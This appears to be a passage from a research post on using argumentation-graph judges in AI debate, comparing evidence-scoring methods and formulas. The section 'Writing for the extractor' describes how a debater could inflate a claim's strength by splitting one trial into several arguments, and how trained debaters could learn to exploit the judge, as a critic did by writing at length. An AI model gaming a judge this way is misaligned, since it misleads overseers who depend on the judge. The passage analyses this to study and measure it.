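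A uniform score of 0.5 avoids having to choose scores, but it treats a clinical trial and an anonymous comment as equally good evidence. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the search system's relevance scores worked worse than 0.5. Han and colleagues had a model rate each passage for ArgRAG, which raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 62.3% to 65.8%. This was still far below the 78.0% that the language model achieved by reading the evidence. The choice of formula seems to matter less. ArgRAG normally uses quadratic energy, and Zhu and colleagues found only minor differences in accuracy when they replaced it with DF-QuAD or a third formula.

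In a debate, the two sides would argue over these numbers. The manufacturer would want its two trials rated 0.9, and its opponent would want them rated 0.2 because the manufacturer selected them. This dispute is about the same facts as the debate, so the formula helps the judge little until someone settles the dispute. The graph does at least show both sides which number they disagree about.

### Writing for the extractor

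A debater that knows how the system works can also tailor its arguments to it. DF-QuAD combines supporters as if each one added something new. One supporter with a strength of 0.5 raises a claim from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose the debater instead presents the same trial as three separate arguments, about the patients' symptoms, their blood tests and their doctors' opinions. If the system rates each at 0.5, their combined strength is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the claim rises to 0.94. Quadratic energy has the same weakness, raising the claim to 0.60 with one such supporter and 0.85 with three. Every statement may be true, in which case the opponent can only dispute the assumption that the three arguments are independent.

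The system could merge arguments that rest on the same evidence, but a model would first have to recognise them. It could also limit each side to a fixed number of arguments, but each debater would then choose its best ones, and the problem of selection would return.

The fact-checking systems worked on documents whose writers did not know about the systems, and Han and colleagues' speakers were addressing human audiences. Debaters trained against a graph-based judge would be rewarded for whatever raised the final strength of their answer, so they could learn to exploit the judge without understanding its formula. Google DeepMind's critic learned to win by writing at great length, and a debater could similarly learn which phrasings the extractor labels as support or which claims it rates highly. Researchers could measure this by training debaters against a graph-based judge and an ordinary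 one, then comparing how often each judge accepts a wrong answer as training continues.
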